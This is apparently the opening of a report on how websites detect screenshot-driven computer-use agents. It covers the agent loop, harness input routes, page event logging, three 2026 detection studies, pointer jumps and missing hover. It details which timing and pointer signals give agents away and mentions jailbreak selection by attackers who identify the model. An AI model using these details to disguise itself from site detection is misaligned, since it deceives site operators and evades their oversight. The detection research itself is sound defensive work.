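# Behavioral signatures of screenshot-driven computer-use agents

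## How a screenshot-driven agent uses a web page, and what the page can record

A screenshot-driven computer-use agent is an AI system that uses screenshots to operate a computer. A model that can interpret images receives a screenshot and returns an action, such as clicking a certain point or typing a word. Other software then carries out the action with mouse and keyboard commands. People give these agents tasks like comparing flights, filling in forms, or moving data through web portals that programs can't access any other way. The agent uses an ordinary browser, so it reaches a website the same way other visitors do.

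Websites want to know which visitors are agents for reasons that include fraud control, visitor statistics and charging for automated access. The traditional clues are weak because many agents run in Chromium browsers with generic user-agent strings (the text a browser uses to identify itself), some run on the user's own machine and home connection, and not all of them declare themselves (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, *FP-Agent*, University of California, Davis, 2026). Since 2025, researchers and bot-detection companies have therefore turned to behavior, such as how the pointer moves, how the page scrolls, how long the pauses last and how text gets into a field. A behavioral signature is a pattern in such actions and their timing that helps identify who or what is using a page. Most of these patterns come from the way developers build agents.

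### The agent loop

At the center of every such system is a cycle that developers call the agent loop. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the reference for developers who connect the company's Claude models to a desktop, gives enough detail to copy it:

1. The developer's application sends the model the user's request, for example to save a picture of a cat, along with the set of actions the model may ask for.
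2. The model asks for a screenshot. The application captures the display and sends back the image.
3. The model returns an action with a position, say a left click at (640, 60). The numbers count pixels across and down from the top left corner of the screenshot.
4. The application performs the click in its own environment.
5. The application captures the screen again, and the model picks its next action from the new image.
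6. The cycle repeats until the model answers in plain text or the application reaches its limit on rounds.

An application carries out the model's actions on the computer. The model gives coordinates in screenshot pixels, and the screenshot may be a different size from the display. If the display is 2,880 pixels wide and the application shrinks its screenshots to 1,440, the application must double the model's coordinates before it clicks, so that (640, 60) becomes (1280, 120). OpenAI also advises developers to convert the coordinates, and it reports strong performance with screenshots scaled down to 1440 × 900 or 1600 × 900.

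Anthropic's list of actions has 17 entries, including several kinds of click, a drag, a scroll by a number of wheel steps, typing, single keys, waiting, and zooming in on part of the screen. A left click takes one coordinate, with no field for the pointer's path or speed, and the typing action takes a string, with no field for keystroke timing. Moving the pointer without clicking, such as to hover over a menu, is a separate action that the model has to request. A model could trace a curved path with a series of these moves, but nothing in the design encourages it to.

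A single reply can also hold several actions. In Anthropic's example, one reply contains a click on a search box, the typing of "pictures of cats" and a request for a new screenshot. The application runs them in order and stops at the first failure. This is fairly new for Claude. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use*, which announced the tool's general release in August 2026, contrasts it with the earlier approach of one action per model call. Anthropic also suggests a prompt that tells the model to take and check a screenshot after each step, and an agent with that prompt will take fewer actions per reply than the same agent without it.

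Other companies use the same cycle. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a 2026 developer guide, describes an application that runs every action in the model's list and then captures the updated screen. Google describes a loop in which its Gemini models propose a click at a coordinate or text to type.

### Operator and its successors

OpenAI released Operator, an agent of this kind, on January 23, 2025 as a research preview for Pro subscribers in the United States. Operator had its own browser and ran on a model named Computer-Using Agent, which combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) divides the loop into perception, reasoning and action. Each screenshot is added to the model's context. The model reasons in words about current and past screenshots and actions, then clicks, scrolls or types. Operator turned to the user for login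 details and CAPTCHAs.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report published at launch, shows how heavily the agent relied on screenshots. When Operator had to copy a long string such as a cryptocurrency address, it almost always read the characters off the screen, even though it could have copied and pasted them, and it made mistakes doing so.

Operator lasted about half a year under its own name. A July 17, 2025 update to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced that it was now part of ChatGPT as "ChatGPT agent" and that its separate site would close. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the successor combined a visual browser with a text-based browser, a command line and direct access to other services' APIs. ChatGPT agent has also been discontinued, and OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work, a mode for longer tasks,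 and to a cloud browser. OpenAI also retired Atlas, its desktop browser with a built-in agent; 9to5Mac's *OpenAI is discontinuing ChatGPT Atlas, its standalone desktop browser* gave August 9, 2026 as the target date.

By late 2026, several products have replaced Operator. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT chooses when to open the cloud browser and may use a connected app instead if that does the job. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser in which the user and ChatGPT work on the same page. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* covers two plugins, one for desktop programs and one for the user's own Chrome. OpenAI lists computer use as a feature of GPT-6.1 Terra in ChatGPT Work, and its sample code for developers uses GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's computer-use tool supports Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude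 Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, among others.

This turnover can make measurements of signatures outdated. Wang and colleagues published their measurements of seven agents in May 2026, and OpenAI has since discontinued two of them, ChatGPT agent and Atlas. Product names are therefore a poor guide to the agents that will visit a website next year, though an agent's design is a somewhat better one.

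### Vision, DOM and hybrid designs

Agents differ in what the model receives as input. A vision-based agent works mainly from the rendered image. A DOM-based agent, such as the popular open-source Browser Use, reads the Document Object Model, the browser's structured representation of the page, in which every button and field has an entry with its own properties. Similar agents read the accessibility tree, a simpler list of roles and labels that browsers maintain for screen readers. Hybrid agents combine screenshots with one of these structures.

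This difference affects how agents behave. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, gives the example of a button below the bottom of the window. A vision-based agent may have to scroll and take another screenshot before it can choose the button, while a DOM-based agent may have the button in its text input from the start, perhaps along with material the page hides from human visitors.

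Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a companion to the computer use tool, is a hybrid. The application gives each element on the page a tag, such as ref_2 for a link, and the model can click either a tag or a pixel position. Anthropic recommends tags wherever the page has a usable accessibility tree, and coordinates for content the tree does not describe, such as canvas drawings or an embedded remote desktop. The same agent can therefore act like a DOM-based agent on one page and a vision-based agent on the next. The tool can also set the value of a form field directly, without typing.

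The categories are also rough because Kang and colleagues sort hybrids by whichever method seems primary, and they call Skyvern, another open-source agent, "vision-first" in one passage and vision- and DOM-based in another. Purely screenshot-driven agents may also be a shrinking share of the agents on the web. Anthropic now steers developers toward the hybrid tool for tasks that stay inside web pages and keeps the screenshot-only tool for work that needs a whole desktop. OpenAI similarly offers developers one toolset for screenshots with mouse and keyboard actions and another for reading page text and using the controls on the page.

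### The model chooses the action, the harness performs it

The harness is the software that takes the screenshots and turns the model's chosen actions into browser input. Much of what looks like the AI's behavior on a page comes from the harness.

OpenAI's sample code for developers carries out the same actions in different ways, so a website that measured their timing would learn which sample a developer had copied and almost nothing about the model. For a click, one version calls the click command of Playwright, a library for controlling browsers, while another runs xdotool, a Linux program that imitates a mouse and keyboard. The xdotool samples also differ from each other. The Ruby sample sets the delay between keystrokes to zero, while the C# sample keeps xdotool's default. For a double click, the C# sample puts 100 milliseconds between the clicks, while the Ruby sample sets no interval.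 Both respond to the model's "wait" action with a pause of exactly two seconds.

Kang and colleagues provide some experimental evidence that an agent's harness, the software and instructions around its model, affects the traces it leaves. They ran three open-source agents, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. AutoGen and Skyvern produced almost no key presses, although both had submitted text, while the number from Browser Use varied widely from session to session. Because the model was the same, these differences must come from the harness. The study did not test one harness with several models. It ran Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT in each company's own harness, so those results can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

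The model itself determines where on a button the click lands, whether a scroll comes first, whether the pointer ever hovers, and much of the waiting time. Its share may be growing, because OpenAI now recommends a different setup, code execution, for GPT-6 Astra. The model writes a short program that uses Playwright or PyAutoGUI (a Python library that controls mouse and keyboard), and the application runs it. The program can contain loops and conditions, and the model can also choose to include gradual pointer movement or delays between keys. Where developers follow this advice, it is harder to separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

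### Three routes by which an action reaches the page

A harness can deliver a click or a keystroke in three ways, and the route affects what the page receives.

With **operating-system input**, the harness imitates a device, and the browser gets events from the system just as it would from a physical mouse. xdotool and PyAutoGUI work this way. Anthropic's reference setup runs a Linux desktop with Firefox on a virtual display, a screen that exists only in memory. The harness can also control things outside the page this way, such as the address bar or a file window.

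A harness can send commands to the browser through Playwright or the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), an interface that lets programs control Chromium browsers. Browser Use, for example, types by sending CDP commands for individual key events. The browser generates the corresponding events inside the page, and the desktop pointer doesn't move.

**Script inside a browser extension.** An extension can run its own script in the page to put a value into a field, click an element or fire other events through the DOM. Anthropic's Chrome extension lets Claude act in the user's own browser and also connects to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Wang and colleagues found that, by default, this extension filled text fields with a single event and no keystrokes. An extension can also send CDP commands through Chrome's debugging interface, so knowing that an agent uses an extension is not enough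 to tell how it clicks.

The browser normally marks events from the first two routes as trusted, meaning that it generated them itself, but does not do so for events that a script creates.

### What page JavaScript can and cannot record

A page can contain listeners, functions that the browser runs when a certain event occurs. A `mousemove` event occurs when the pointer moves, `mousedown` and `mouseup` occur when a mouse button is pressed and released, and `click` follows if both happen on the same element. A `wheel` event occurs in response to a mouse wheel or a similar trackpad gesture. A `scroll` event occurs when the page scrolls for any reason, so a script that jumps straight to an element produces `scroll` without `wheel`.

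The keyboard events are `keydown` and `keyup`. A text field also fires `input` each time its text changes, which for ordinary typing means once per character. Pasting a sentence therefore fires one `input` event, while typing it fires dozens. The field fires `change` when the visitor leaves it after altering its content.

Each event carries a timestamp, and most measurements in this field are differences between two timestamps. The time from `keydown` to `keyup` is the hold latency, the time between keystrokes is the inter-key latency, and the time between any two consecutive recorded actions is the inter-event interval. A website needs little to collect this data. Kang and colleagues' logging script listens for about two dozen event types and records the time and element for each. It records pointer movement at most once every 16 milliseconds, which matches the refresh rate of a 60 Hz screen.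 The script keeps the events in memory and sends them when the visitor leaves or hides the page, or when there are more than 5,000, so that the logging does not disturb the network traffic that the researchers also wanted to study.

The timestamps reflect when the browser processed an event, which can be later than when the harness sent it. Wang and colleagues found that the key timings they recorded for Browser Use did not match the delays in its source code. They suspect that the browser held events back and then processed them in bursts.

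Much of the agent's operation is hidden from the page. Taking a screenshot ordinarily triggers no event, since the harness captures the image from the browser or the display, outside the page's code. The user's prompt and the model's reasoning travel between the application and the model provider without passing through the website. With Anthropic's browser tool, the site receives the network address of the machine running the browser, and the model receives only the page content that the application passes on. The page's event listeners record nothing while the model works out its next step. A person who reads a paragraph or answers the phone without touching the mouse leaves the same kind of gap, and an observer can only infer what happened during it from its length and from what comes before and after.

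### One action in three versions

The table lists the main events when a person, a fixed script and an agent each open a page, click the search box and type "cat". The person uses a mouse and a physical keyboard. The script is a short Playwright program that finds the box by its name in the HTML, clicks it and calls Playwright's `fill` command. The agent works from screenshots, and its harness uses Playwright to click at the coordinates the model gives and to type key by key.

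| Stage | Person | Fixed script | Screenshot-driven agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page opens | `load`, then scattered `mousemove` events | `load`, then hardly any gap | `load`, then a gap while the model processes the screenshot |
| Reaching the box | Many `mousemove` events along a path | One `mousemove`, at the center of the box | One `mousemove`, at the point the model chose |
| Click | `mousedown`, `focus`, a short hold, `mouseup`, `click` | `mousedown`, `focus`, `mouseup`, `click` in immediate succession | `mousedown`, `focus`, `mouseup`, `click` in immediate succession |
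| Before typing | A pause while the hand moves to the keyboard | No pause | No pause if both actions came in one reply; otherwise another round of the loop |
| Typing "cat" | `keydown` c, `input`, `keydown` a, `input`, `keyup` c, `keyup` a, `keydown` t, `input`, `keyup` t | One `input` with the whole word | `keydown` c, `input`, `keyup` c, then the same for a and t, a few milliseconds apart or less |
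| Leaving the box | `change` | `change` | A gap for the next screenshot and decision, then `change` |

Wang and colleagues frequently saw their human participants type as the person does here, pressing the second key before releasing the first. The agent's single `mousemove` also follows their recordings. The fixed script has one too, so that row distinguishes people from software but is little help in identifying which software. In this example, the gap before the click and the separate keystrokes distinguish the agent from the script.

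None of the columns holds in every case. A person on a phone leaves no pointer path, and a person who pastes a word or lets the browser fill in an address produces something close to the script's single `input` event. The agent's column depends on its harness. Wang and colleagues observed that ChatGPT agent, Atlas and Perplexity's Comet browser pasted their text, so the typing row would be quite different for them.

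### How researchers score a detector

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 human sessions and 100 agent sessions, and labels 110 of them as agents, 90 correctly. Its precision, the share of sessions labeled as agents that really are agents, is 90/110, or 0.82. Its recall, the share of agent sessions it detects, is 90/100, or 0.90. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.86 out of a maximum of 1. For a detector that distinguishes several agents, macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare agent counts as much as a common one. The false-positive rate is the share of human sessions wrongly labeled as agents, in this case 20/1,000, or 2 percent. Precision also depends on the mix of visitors. With 10 agent sessions instead of 100, and the same 1,000 human sessions, the detector would correctly label 9 agents but still mislabel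 20 people, so its precision would fall to 0.31.

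## Three 2026 experiments that recorded agents on websites

Most public measurements of these signs come from three university experiments published in 2026. Wang and colleagues released FP-Agent in May. *Known By Their Actions*, by Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, reported a University of Oxford experiment the same month. Kang and colleagues released a system called MARK in June and have since revised their paper.

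The Davis team wanted to tell agents from people and from one another. The Amherst team had the same aim, but also recorded conventional web crawlers and the network traffic behind each visit. The Oxford team recorded no people. They assumed that a website's visitor was already known to be an agent and tried to identify the model behind it. They were concerned about security, because an attacker who knows the model can pick a jailbreak (a text that gets a model past its safeguards) that already works on it.

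### The agents, and which of them work from screenshots

Wang and colleagues tested seven agents much as a user would get them: ChatGPT agent, Atlas, Comet, Claude's Chrome extension, Manus, and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern. Each completed about 1,000 runs. ChatGPT agent and Manus ran on their providers' machines, and the rest ran locally. The team fixed the versions of Browser Use and Skyvern, but the companies behind the other agents could have changed them at any time during the experiment.

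MARK is much smaller, with 30 runs of each of six agents, or 180 agent sessions. Three of the agents, Browser Use, Skyvern and Microsoft's AutoGen, shared one model. The others were the computer-use agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The June version of the paper labels the OpenAI agent Operator and gives its model as GPT-5.5. Operator had become part of ChatGPT by then, so these recordings must come from a successor.

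Lugoloobi and colleagues tested 14 models in the same harness. They ran nine on their own hardware: four Qwen models, two GLM models, two of Google's Gemma models, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained specifically to operate screens. They used the other five (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite) through the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. The harness was Midscene.js, an open-source library that shows the model only screenshots and translates its actions into Playwright commands. Each model attempted the same 1,050 tasks once, for a total of 14,700 sessions. The team also repeated part of the experiment with Browser Use as the harness, using six of the models and two of the four task sets.

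Only the main Oxford setting was built to be screenshot-driven. FP-Agent and MARK include agents of different designs, and for some agents there is little evidence of which design they use.

| Agent | Recorded by | What the model works from |
|---|---|---|
| 14 models in Midscene.js | Lugoloobi and colleagues | Screenshots only |
| Claude's computer-use agent | Kang and colleagues | Screenshots |
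| OpenAI's agent, labeled Operator | Kang and colleagues | Mainly screenshots |
| Gemini's computer-use agent | Kang and colleagues | Screenshots in one passage of the June paper, screenshots and DOM in another |
| ChatGPT agent | Wang and colleagues | Screenshots in its visual browser, with a text browser alongside |
| Atlas, Comet, Claude's Chrome extension | Wang and colleagues | Probably screenshots, judging by how they scroll |
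| Skyvern | Davis and Amherst teams | Screenshots and DOM |
| Manus | Wang and colleagues | Probably the DOM, judging by how it scrolls |
| AutoGen | Kang and colleagues | Accessibility tree, with marks on the page's elements |
| Browser Use | All three teams | DOM |

For the entries that rest on scrolling, the Davis team inferred the agents' designs from its own recordings, so it would be circular to use those recordings as proof of how screenshot-driven agents scroll. The name "Claude" refers to a Chrome extension in FP-Agent, a computer-use agent in MARK, and Opus 4.6 inside a third-party harness in the Oxford data, so a difference between two studies' figures for Claude could easily come from their harnesses.

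### Websites and tasks

FP-Agent uses a website built for the study, with three tasks. In the first, the agent books a same-day flight from San Francisco to New York, choosing flight UA800 and seat 20E, setting the remaining options in drop-down menus, and making up the traveler and payment details. In the second, it searches for keyboards, filters for those under $50, and adds the first three to the cart. In the third, it reads a forum thread about which chatbot people prefer and posts a summary as a reply. Together, the tasks cover most ordinary actions on a web page, but not drag-and-drop, which some of the agents don't support.

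The prompts sometimes specify how the agents should interact with the page. The flight prompt tells them to click the date field to open a calendar, and the forum prompt tells them to type the reply and not paste it. The flight form is therefore better evidence of how an agent fills in text by default, while the forum task tests whether it will change its method when asked. With only three prompts, a thousand runs mostly show how consistently an agent behaves on the same task.

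The strength of the Oxford data is instead its variety of tasks, each attempted once per model. In 600 of them, the agent answers a question using Wikipedia. These questions come from two existing test sets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and FRAMES, and need facts from several pages. In another 450 tasks, from WebShop and DeepShop, the agent matches a product description on Amazon and fills a cart, but does not log in or pay. Because the researchers don't control these live websites, they injected their recording script through the browser. Each session was limited to 300 seconds and 40 rounds of the agent loop.

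Weak models often ran out of rounds. Of 75 FRAMES questions held back for testing, Claude Opus 4.6 finished 72 and UI-TARS-1.5-7B finished 10. Much of this data therefore shows agents failing, and the same agents probably behave differently when they succeed.

Kang and colleagues designed their pages to expose differences in how agents perceive a page. Their website has seven small pages covering five scenarios:

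- Three pages show a text field for an email address and a button. Two of them look identical, but the button works on only one. On the third, the button has an icon in place of a word.
- A panel of text has a button at the bottom. The visitor scrolls down to reach it, and clicking it brings up a counterargument.
- A button appears only while the pointer is over the panel that contains it. An agent that reads the HTML might find the button without hovering.
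- A quiz has answer buttons whose internal IDs don't match their visible text, so an agent that goes by the IDs may choose a different answer from one that goes by the screen.
- After a click, a confirmation takes between 1.5 and 3 seconds to appear, with the exact delay set at random. Some agents may wait for it and others may move on.

The hover and quiz pages come closest to a direct test of whether an agent uses the image or the code underneath. The prompt limits what the recordings can show about pace, because agents were instructed to visit the pages in order, perform one short interaction on each, never ask the user anything and "keep moving". An agent on a real errand might well spend longer on each page. The delay page has no data for Claude, Gemini or Skyvern in the June version, because they skipped it in all 30 of their runs.

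### The human comparison groups

The FP-Agent paper reports 56 participants, all undergraduates who took part for extra credit and used their own computers. It also reports 546 human sessions, but 56 people doing nine runs each would produce only 504. The other 42 sessions are unexplained. The paper's table of browser fingerprints fits the lower number. The most common human fingerprint in the table accounts for 12.50 percent of the human data, which is exactly 63 of 504 sessions, or seven students with nine runs each. No whole number of sessions out of 546 rounds to 12.50 percent.

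The discrepancy matters less than it may seem, since there are 56 people either way. One person's sessions resemble each other, so 500 sessions from 56 students show much less about how people vary than 500 sessions from 500 different people would. The students also repeated tasks, since there were nine runs and only three tasks, and people generally get faster at a form they have filled in before.

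MARK's human sample is 30 people, who each went through the seven pages once. Their rules matched the agents' instructions, so they could not return to a page and had to close the browser tab at the end. Some people were reluctant to type anything into an unfamiliar newsletter form, so the researchers told participants that they could enter a real or invented email address and that the form would not submit it anywhere.

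To protect participants' privacy, the team had them use the authors' laptop, which kept their own network addresses out of the logs but tied the whole human group to one machine. A classifier that sees browser or network features could appear to recognize people when it has only learned to recognize the laptop. FP-Agent has a milder version of this problem. Its students brought their own computers, which made it less likely that a student and an agent would share a browser fingerprint, and Wang and colleagues warn that such overlap may well occur in practice. Behavioral features are less affected, although a borrowed laptop can change how someone types or moves the pointer.

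MARK also includes 30 sessions from each of three traditional crawlers, Scrapy, Heritrix and Apache Nutch. These crawlers don't run JavaScript, so they produced no clicks, scrolls or keystrokes to compare. None of the three experiments recorded an ordinary browser-automation script like the Playwright example in the previous section. Their data can show how agents differ from people and from one another, but we still have to infer how an agent's behavior differs from a fixed script's mostly from what we know about how each one works.

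### What the scripts recorded

Before training a classifier, each team reduced every session to a list of values called features, such as the average time a key stays down. The teams chose very different features.

FP-Agent has 50 behavioral features: 24 for the mouse, 16 for typing and 10 for scrolling. The mouse features include a path's curvature and direction. A "movement" is a series of `mousemove` events that ends with a click or with 250 milliseconds of inactivity, a threshold within the range of human reaction times. The typing features include the time between keystrokes, how long keys are held, paste events and use of the delete keys. Another 418 features describe the browser, such as its fonts and screen size. Apart from the gaps between keystrokes, no feature measures the pause between actions, so the published analysis reveals little about an agent's thinking time. Other researchers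 could calculate those pauses from the data, which Wang and colleagues have made public along with the code for the website, the data collection and the classifier.

By contrast, 15 of the Oxford team's 41 features describe timing, including the wait before the first action, the average interval between clicks, and whether the agent slows down in the second half of a session. The rest cover behavior such as the number of pages visited, where clicks fall on the screen, how far down the agent scrolls and how often it uses the back button. The script records only clicks, key presses, scrolling, focus changes and page changes. Because it doesn't record pointer movements or key releases, Lugoloobi and colleagues cannot measure hovering or hold latency. A program outside the page assigns the timestamps, so their timings may differ slightly from what a website's own script would record.

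MARK records the widest range of signals. Its 108 behavioral features include pointer path length, key-hold times, inter-event intervals, scroll depth, time on each page and whether the visitor completed the task. Separate sets of features describe request timing, the encrypted connection and the HTTP headers. With so many features and only 30 sessions per agent, a classifier can easily learn incidental patterns specific to this setup, and testing it on more runs of the same seven pages might not reveal the mistake.

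The table sets out which questions each experiment can help answer.

| Study | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| FP-Agent (Wang and colleagues) | How seven agents differ from students in pointer movement, scrolling and text entry; how consistent each agent is over many runs | Whether a trait comes from the model or the harness; how agents behave outside three scripted tasks; typical pauses between actions, without a new analysis of the data |
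| *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi and colleagues) | How models differ in timing, scrolling and clicking when all work from screenshots in the same harness; what changes with a second harness | How agents differ from people; pointer paths, hovering or key-hold times |
| MARK (Kang and colleagues) | How agents handle hover-only buttons, misleading IDs and, where they reached that page, delayed feedback; how agents and people behave on the same pages | Reliable rates for rare behavior; the pace of longer, more natural tasks; human browser and network traits independent of one laptop |

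## Pointer movement: jumps to the target and missing hover

A person has to move the pointer to a button before clicking it, and the page can record that movement. Most agents instead produce a pointer jump, in which the pointer's position changes to the target from one event to the next, with no movement recorded in between.

### Why a click command produces a jump

A command such as "left click at (640, 60)" specifies where to click but not the path the pointer should take. The harness has to put the pointer at that point, press the button and release it. Playwright's mouse click does these steps one straight after another. The browser reports only the positions it receives, so it fires a single `mousemove` event at the new position and none for the points along the way.

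To produce a path, the harness would have to track the pointer's position, calculate a series of points between it and the target, and send a separate move for each. It would also have to wait between moves, because browsers can merge moves that arrive almost together. Twenty points sent in one burst might still reach the page as a jump.

Developers have little reason to add pointer movement. Most pages respond to a click the same way however the pointer got there, and a half-second movement before each click would add a minute to a 120-click task. A simple path also wouldn't look much like a person's. Elmore and Wolters note in *Introducing Precursor*, a product announcement from the web-security company Cloudflare, that people's movements curve with the wrist, tremble and overshoot.

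### How long a person takes to reach a target

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a relation between the time an aimed movement takes and the distance and size of the target. Researchers now often write Fitts's law as

MT = a + b log2(D/W + 1)

where MT is the movement time, D the distance to the target and W the target's width. The constants a and b come from fitting the formula to measured movements, so they depend on the person and the device.

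If the pointer is 600 pixels from a button 40 pixels wide, D/W + 1 is 16, and its base-2 logarithm is 4. With illustrative values of a = 0.1 seconds and b = 0.15 seconds, the movement takes 0.1 + 0.15 × 4 = 0.7 seconds. A browser that reports the pointer's position 60 times a second would fire about 42 `mousemove` events during the movement, but only one for an agent that jumps to the button.

The exact constants matter little here. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) uses a = 0.05 seconds with the same b, which gives 0.65 seconds and 39 events. The rate over a whole session is lower because people's hands also rest. The study estimates an average of about 15 `mousemove` events per second, based on data from people solving CAPTCHAs.

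Fitts's law also predicts how movement time changes with a target's distance and width. If the button in the example were 1,200 pixels away, the movement would take about 0.84 seconds. Halving the button's width at the original distance would have the same effect, since only the ratio of distance to width matters. An agent's jump takes no time at any distance, and there is no obvious reason a model would take longer to choose a button across the screen than one beside the pointer. A website could in principle check whether a visitor takes longer to reach small and distant targets, but none of the 2026 experiments reports such a test.

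### Recorded jumps

Wang and colleagues found the jump in all seven agents they studied. The agents produced mouse events only when they clicked, always as a single `mousemove` followed immediately by `mousedown` and `mouseup` at the same point. The team treated 250 milliseconds of inactivity as the end of a movement, but this rule can't have hidden a slow path because they saw no pointer activity between clicks.

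In Wang and colleagues' classifier, the range of a movement's angle of curvature ranked second in importance among 468 features, behind only the presence of a paste event. Calculating an angle requires at least three points, but an agent's movement has only one. The classifier records −1 for any feature that can't be computed, so the curvature feature probably works largely as a marker for sessions with no pointer path. Its high rank is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier would handle an agent whose pointer did move.

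Choudhary and colleagues recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright. The ten tasks included filling in a form, logging in, reading Wikipedia and dragging an object. Here too, the pointer moved little or not at all before clicks. Each click lasted less than 2 milliseconds from `mousedown` to `mouseup`, while the people in the CAPTCHA data held the button for about 110 milliseconds on average. FP-Agent has no feature for click duration, so the Munich data adds a second pointer sign besides the jump. The team attributes both signs to the automation software and not to the model's reasoning.

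These sessions are only indirect evidence about screenshot-driven agents, because the paper describes how Claude was connected to the browser but not whether it received screenshots. The team did not test agents that send input through the operating system, and expects their results to differ. With a harness built on xdotool, the pointer would probably still jump, since xdotool's basic move command also takes just a destination, but none of the 2026 experiments tests that method separately.

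A definition of a jump that includes a time limit can miss the jumps agents make. Choudhary and colleagues define a jump as a move of more than 100 pixels in less than 50 milliseconds, and calculate the share of clicks that come within 100 milliseconds after one. The share was zero in every agent session and around 5 percent for people. They attribute the zero to Playwright not sending such moves, but the time limit alone could produce it. If an agent sends one `mousemove` per click and several seconds pass between clicks, no two of its recorded positions are less than 50 milliseconds apart, so even a move across the whole screen doesn't count as a jump. The paper's appendix defines jumps without the time limit and describes automation software as typically jumping to the target and then clicking.

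### Did Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT really move the pointer?

Kang and colleagues appear to contradict the finding that agents' pointers jump to the target. They write that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT showed "actual mouse movement from one click point to the next", which they attribute to the agents' reliance on screenshots. Their evidence is trajectory length, the sum of the distances between successive recorded positions. On the pages with an email field and a button, all three agents' pointers covered more than 150 pixels.

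A pointer jump also has a length. The table compares three ways of moving the pointer 600 pixels from one click point to the next, several seconds after the first click. The figures for the human path are illustrative.

| Measure | Jump | Straight path in 42 steps | Curved human path |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mousemove` events | 1 | 42 | 42 |
| Trajectory length | 600 px | 600 px | 680 px |
| Straight-line distance divided by trajectory length | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
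| Steps longer than 100 px | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps longer than 100 px that take under 50 ms | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Trajectory length can distinguish a direct route from a wandering one, but not a jump from a straight path. On the email pages, an agent might click the field, type an address and click the button next to it. That produces two recorded positions, and the trajectory length is the distance between them. A length of 150 pixels would be unremarkable for a field and a neighboring button.

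Jumps would also explain why some agents had short trajectories. AutoGen and Skyvern pressed almost no keys, so they may well have set the field's value without clicking it. The button would then be the only thing they clicked on the page, and a single recorded position would give a trajectory length of zero. AutoGen's pointer moved farther on the page with the scrolling panel, which gives an agent more to do with the mouse.

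The paper's plot of key presses and mouse movements per session provides another hint. According to its caption, the agents generally used the keyboard more than the mouse, except for Skyvern. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT made around 40 to 70 key presses. If the plot counts `mousemove` events, a single human-style movement of 0.7 seconds would produce about that many events, and a session with several such movements would produce far more mouse events than key presses.

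The sampling rate can't explain the conflict. MARK records the pointer at most once every 16 milliseconds according to one passage of the paper, and at most once every millisecond according to another. Such a limit could make a very fast path look like a jump, but it can't add intermediate positions to a real jump.

The harness is a more serious possibility. The two studies ran Claude in different harnesses, and the one Kang and colleagues used might have moved the pointer gradually, in which case both teams could be right. But Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all identified their browser as headless Chrome, which runs without a visible window. With no desktop window to click, the harness must have sent its input directly to the browser. Wang and colleagues' source-code checks and recordings link that method to pointer jumps in Browser Use and Skyvern.

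The three agents also had almost identical network traces, which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that they may share infrastructure. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI seem unlikely to share a system for operating browsers. A simpler explanation is that the researchers ran all three models through similar software on the same machine. If so, the agents' agreement is closer to one observation of that software than to three observations of screenshot-driven agents.

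The conflict therefore most likely comes from the choice of measure. Some harnesses may move the pointer gradually, but the reported lengths can be explained without that. Counting the `mousemove` events between two clicks would settle the question, since a jump produces only one event while a gradual path produces dozens. For now, Wang and colleagues have the stronger evidence because they describe the sequence of events itself.

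Kang and colleagues report that small differences in pointer movement and key presses help to separate Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. If the pointers jumped to their targets, the differences in trajectory length reflect which points the models clicked and in what order.

### Missing hover

A pointer that jumps to its target skips everything in between. Many pages react to the pointer before any click, for example by opening a menu, showing a tooltip, or revealing a delete button at the end of a row. The browser fires `mouseover` when the pointer enters an element, and the page's CSS can change the element's appearance while the pointer is over it. A person moving the pointer across the page triggers many of these reactions by accident.

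An agent that moves the pointer only to click triggers hover events only at its click points. The pointer then normally stays put until the next action, so it may rest for several seconds on a button the agent has already clicked. Akamai, a content-delivery and security company, similarly describes agents as producing few, purposeful mouse events and people as wandering and backtracking more. No one has yet published how often people and agents hover over things they don't click.

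Controls that appear only on hover are particularly hard for an agent that works from screenshots. The control isn't in the image until the pointer is over the right area, so the model has to guess from the rest of the image that it should move there. The harness then has to move the pointer and take another screenshot before the model can find the control.

On the hover page that Kang and colleagues built, only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the hidden button. Both read the page's structure, which can list a button before it is visible, while Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT work mainly from screenshots. These five results fit the expectation, but Skyvern also failed to click the button even though it receives information from the DOM. Skyvern gives its model a shortened list of the elements that a visitor can interact with, which may leave out a button that is still invisible.

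The prompt weakens the test because it told the agents their job was "not to fully solve each page". An agent could click somewhere on the panel, see nothing happen and move on while still following the prompt. Failing to click the button therefore doesn't prove that an agent would miss a menu it needed for a real task, such as finding a shop's returns page.

A successful click also doesn't prove that an agent deliberately hovered. If Browser Use found the button in the DOM and then sent a mouse click to its position, the pointer would have entered the panel as part of that click. The page logged a separate event whenever hovering revealed the button, which could show how long the button was visible before the click, but the paper discusses only the clicks for this page. It also omits how many of the 30 human participants found the button. Without that number, a website can't treat a missed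 hover control as a sign of an agent, since people miss such controls too.

### Where the clicks land

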